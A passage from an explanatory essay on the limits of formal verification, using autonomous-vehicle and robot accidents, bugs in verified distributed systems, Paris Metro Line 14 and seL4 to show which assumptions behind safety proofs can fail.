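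She survived with serious injuries. Cruise had tested its cars on the road and in simulation, and California had permitted it to carry passengers without a driver. Neither the testing nor the permission proved how the cars would behave. Even a correct proof that the car pulls over after every side impact would not have protected her.

Premise 4 failed here because the rule relied on the classification being right. Premise 5 is doubtful too, because "the car leaves the lane after a side impact" does not rule out dragging someone. Leaving the traffic lane is usually safer than blocking it, but a human driver who had felt the bump would have got out to look.

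Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay in place after such a crash. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is rare enough that testers could drive for years without encountering one.

A different fallback failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that too many requests had arrived at once, causing a backlog. Cars waiting for answers stopped in the middle of the street and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended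 its service.

Each car's rule was sensible by itself. Asking for help works if requests are rare and do not all arrive at once, which is another assumption about the environment. A model with one car and one helper would not have shown the problem, and a model of the whole fleet would have shown it only if someone had thought to include a power cut.

The simplest of these accidents happened at a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022. A robot arm that was playing several children at once grabbed a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Officials of the Russian chess federations said that he had moved before the arm finished its own move. The arm's rules apparently depended on nobody reaching over the board during its turn. There is no public record of how anyone had checked the robot. Chess has a finite set of positions and exact rules, but a complete list of those positions would not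 include where the players' hands are.

### Where the bugs lay in verified systems

None of the accidents above involved a system with a full formal proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with computer-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). These research prototypes store data on several servers and keep the copies consistent, even if messages arrive late or a server crashes.

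The team found sixteen bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied a duplicate of an old message and overwrote newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted programs that had not passed the check |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out one request several times |

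The connecting layer is ordinary, unverified code, and the proofs contain an incorrect description of it. For example, Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's entire request. When it returned only part of a request, the server crashed. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. These bugs belong to premises 3 and 4.

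The specification bug in IronFleet falls under premise 5. The team that reported it gave a machine-checked proof that the specification allows a single request to leave a counter at any value. The developers did not consider this a bug because they understood the intended guarantee differently. Experts can therefore agree on everything a verified system does and still disagree about whether it is correct.

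The faults in the verification tools undermine something that the five premises take for granted, namely that the check took place. In IronFleet, two of them combined:

1. The package contained a 64-bit proving program with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started.
2. The verifier printed its usual summary, which listed no errors, and then a separate message about the crash.
3. The build tool read the summary and ignored the rest.
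4. It therefore treated every program as verified, even one that included a statement known to be false.

The team found no bugs in the core of the verifier, which does the logical reasoning. A proof that a second program can check, such as the set of states a search visited, gives some protection against faults in the surrounding tools.

These results are evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a proved component fails only if the programmers make a mistake in the code and a second mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

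The team warns against comparing the numbers directly, because the unverified systems are much larger, do far more, and have many more users to report bugs. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects that the comparison should be with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. The objection is fair, because the study shows that the proofs worked where they applied but not that they were the best use of the effort. The question has also changed since 2017, because AI systems now write proofs for a fraction of the earlier cost.

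Most of the bugs were easy to find by testing the boundary between verified and unverified code, which is only a few hundred lines long in a typical system. The team built a set of tests for this boundary, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. WPA2 also failed at a boundary, between a handshake and an encryption method that each had a correct proof.

An earlier study of compilers, which translate programs into machine code, found a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues report that Yang and others tested eleven compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Yang's team traced CompCert's wrong translations to parts that the proof did not cover. After about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong translations in the proved parts.

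### Verified systems in service

Some verified systems have long service records. Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method, which involves refining a formal specification step by step into a program and proving every step. This took more than 27,000 proofs and produced about 86,000 lines of code. In 2007, engineers who work with the method reported that nobody had found a bug in this software since the proofs were finished, in testing or in nine years of service, and that the first version was still running.

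The line's builders also made the environment easier to describe. The trains run in closed tunnels on their own tracks, and glass doors along the platforms keep passengers away from them. A model of the line can leave out most of the pedestrians, cyclists and broken traffic lights that a model of a street would need. The tunnels and doors thus help make premise 4 true. The line's good record is evidence for the proofs and the platform doors together, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

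seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that decides what every other program on a computer may do. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that about 8,700 lines of code do what their specification requires. The work took around 20 person-years. Testing had found 16 errors in the code, and the proof then exposed another 144. In a later American research programme, security testers received full control of one compartment of the mission computer in an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They could crash that compartment but could not break out of it.

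Even this proof depends on the processor behaving as modeled. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read kernel memory. seL4's developers, like those of other operating systems, had to add a countermeasure. The proof was still correct, but premise 3 failed because the model of the processor did not include the leak.

### How far a list of cases can be trusted

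Any collection of accidents is a biased sample. Investigators write reports about aircraft that crash, not about landings in which the same rules worked. A list of seven accidents would look the same whether they came from ten controllers or ten million, so it can't show how often checked controllers fail or whether they fail more often than other controllers.

Estimating an accident rate also requires knowing how much the system was used without an accident. The flaw behind Qantas 72 affected one flight in more than 28 million hours of use. By October 2023, Cruise had driven only a few million miles without a human in the car, too few to estimate the rate of a rare event from one case. Nobody has published how many games the chess robot played.

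The successes are a selected sample too. People write about line 14 and seL4 because they went well, and few teams publish long accounts of proofs they abandoned. Engineers also tend to attempt proofs for systems whose surroundings they can describe, so verified systems might have better records even if the proofs contributed nothing.

Fonseca and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they chose the systems before looking for bugs. But they studied only three systems and mainly examined source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere, for example in the operating system.

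Although the sample is biased, each case proves that a premise can fail and comes with a detailed account of how it did. The bias also gives some weight to the absence of reported errors in the proved core of seL4 and the proved software of line 14, because specialists would have every reason to publish such an error and it would be well known among them.

In most of these accidents, the controller did what its designers had specified, and the mistake concerned a runway, a sensor, a crowd of waiting cars or a child. The way the cases were selected does not obviously explain this pattern. Remote Agent is the exception. Its error was in the program itself, and it is the case where listing more states would most clearly have helped.

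| Case | Assurance beforehand | Premise that failed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | Model checking of another part of the executive; over 300 hours of system tests | 2: nobody had listed the states of the code that deadlocked | Interrupted experiment, no damage |
| Lufthansa 2904, 1993 | Certification by test and review | 4: a landed aircraft soon loads both legs or spins up its wheels | 2 dead, 51 seriously injured |
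| Qantas 72, 2008 | Certification by test and review, with requirements in a formal language | 4: a faulty unit does not produce spikes 1.2 seconds apart | At least 119 injured, 12 of them seriously |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Road tests, simulation and a state permit | 4: the software classifies crashes correctly; 5 is also doubtful | 1 pedestrian seriously injured |
| Waymo robotaxis, 2025 | Road tests, simulation and a state permit | 4: remote staff can answer in time | Blocked streets |
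| Chess robot, 2022 | No public record | 4: players keep their hands away during the robot's turn | 1 broken finger |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, 2017 | Machine-checked proofs | 3, 4 and 5 in different bugs; some checks had not really taken place | None known; researchers found the bugs in prototypes |
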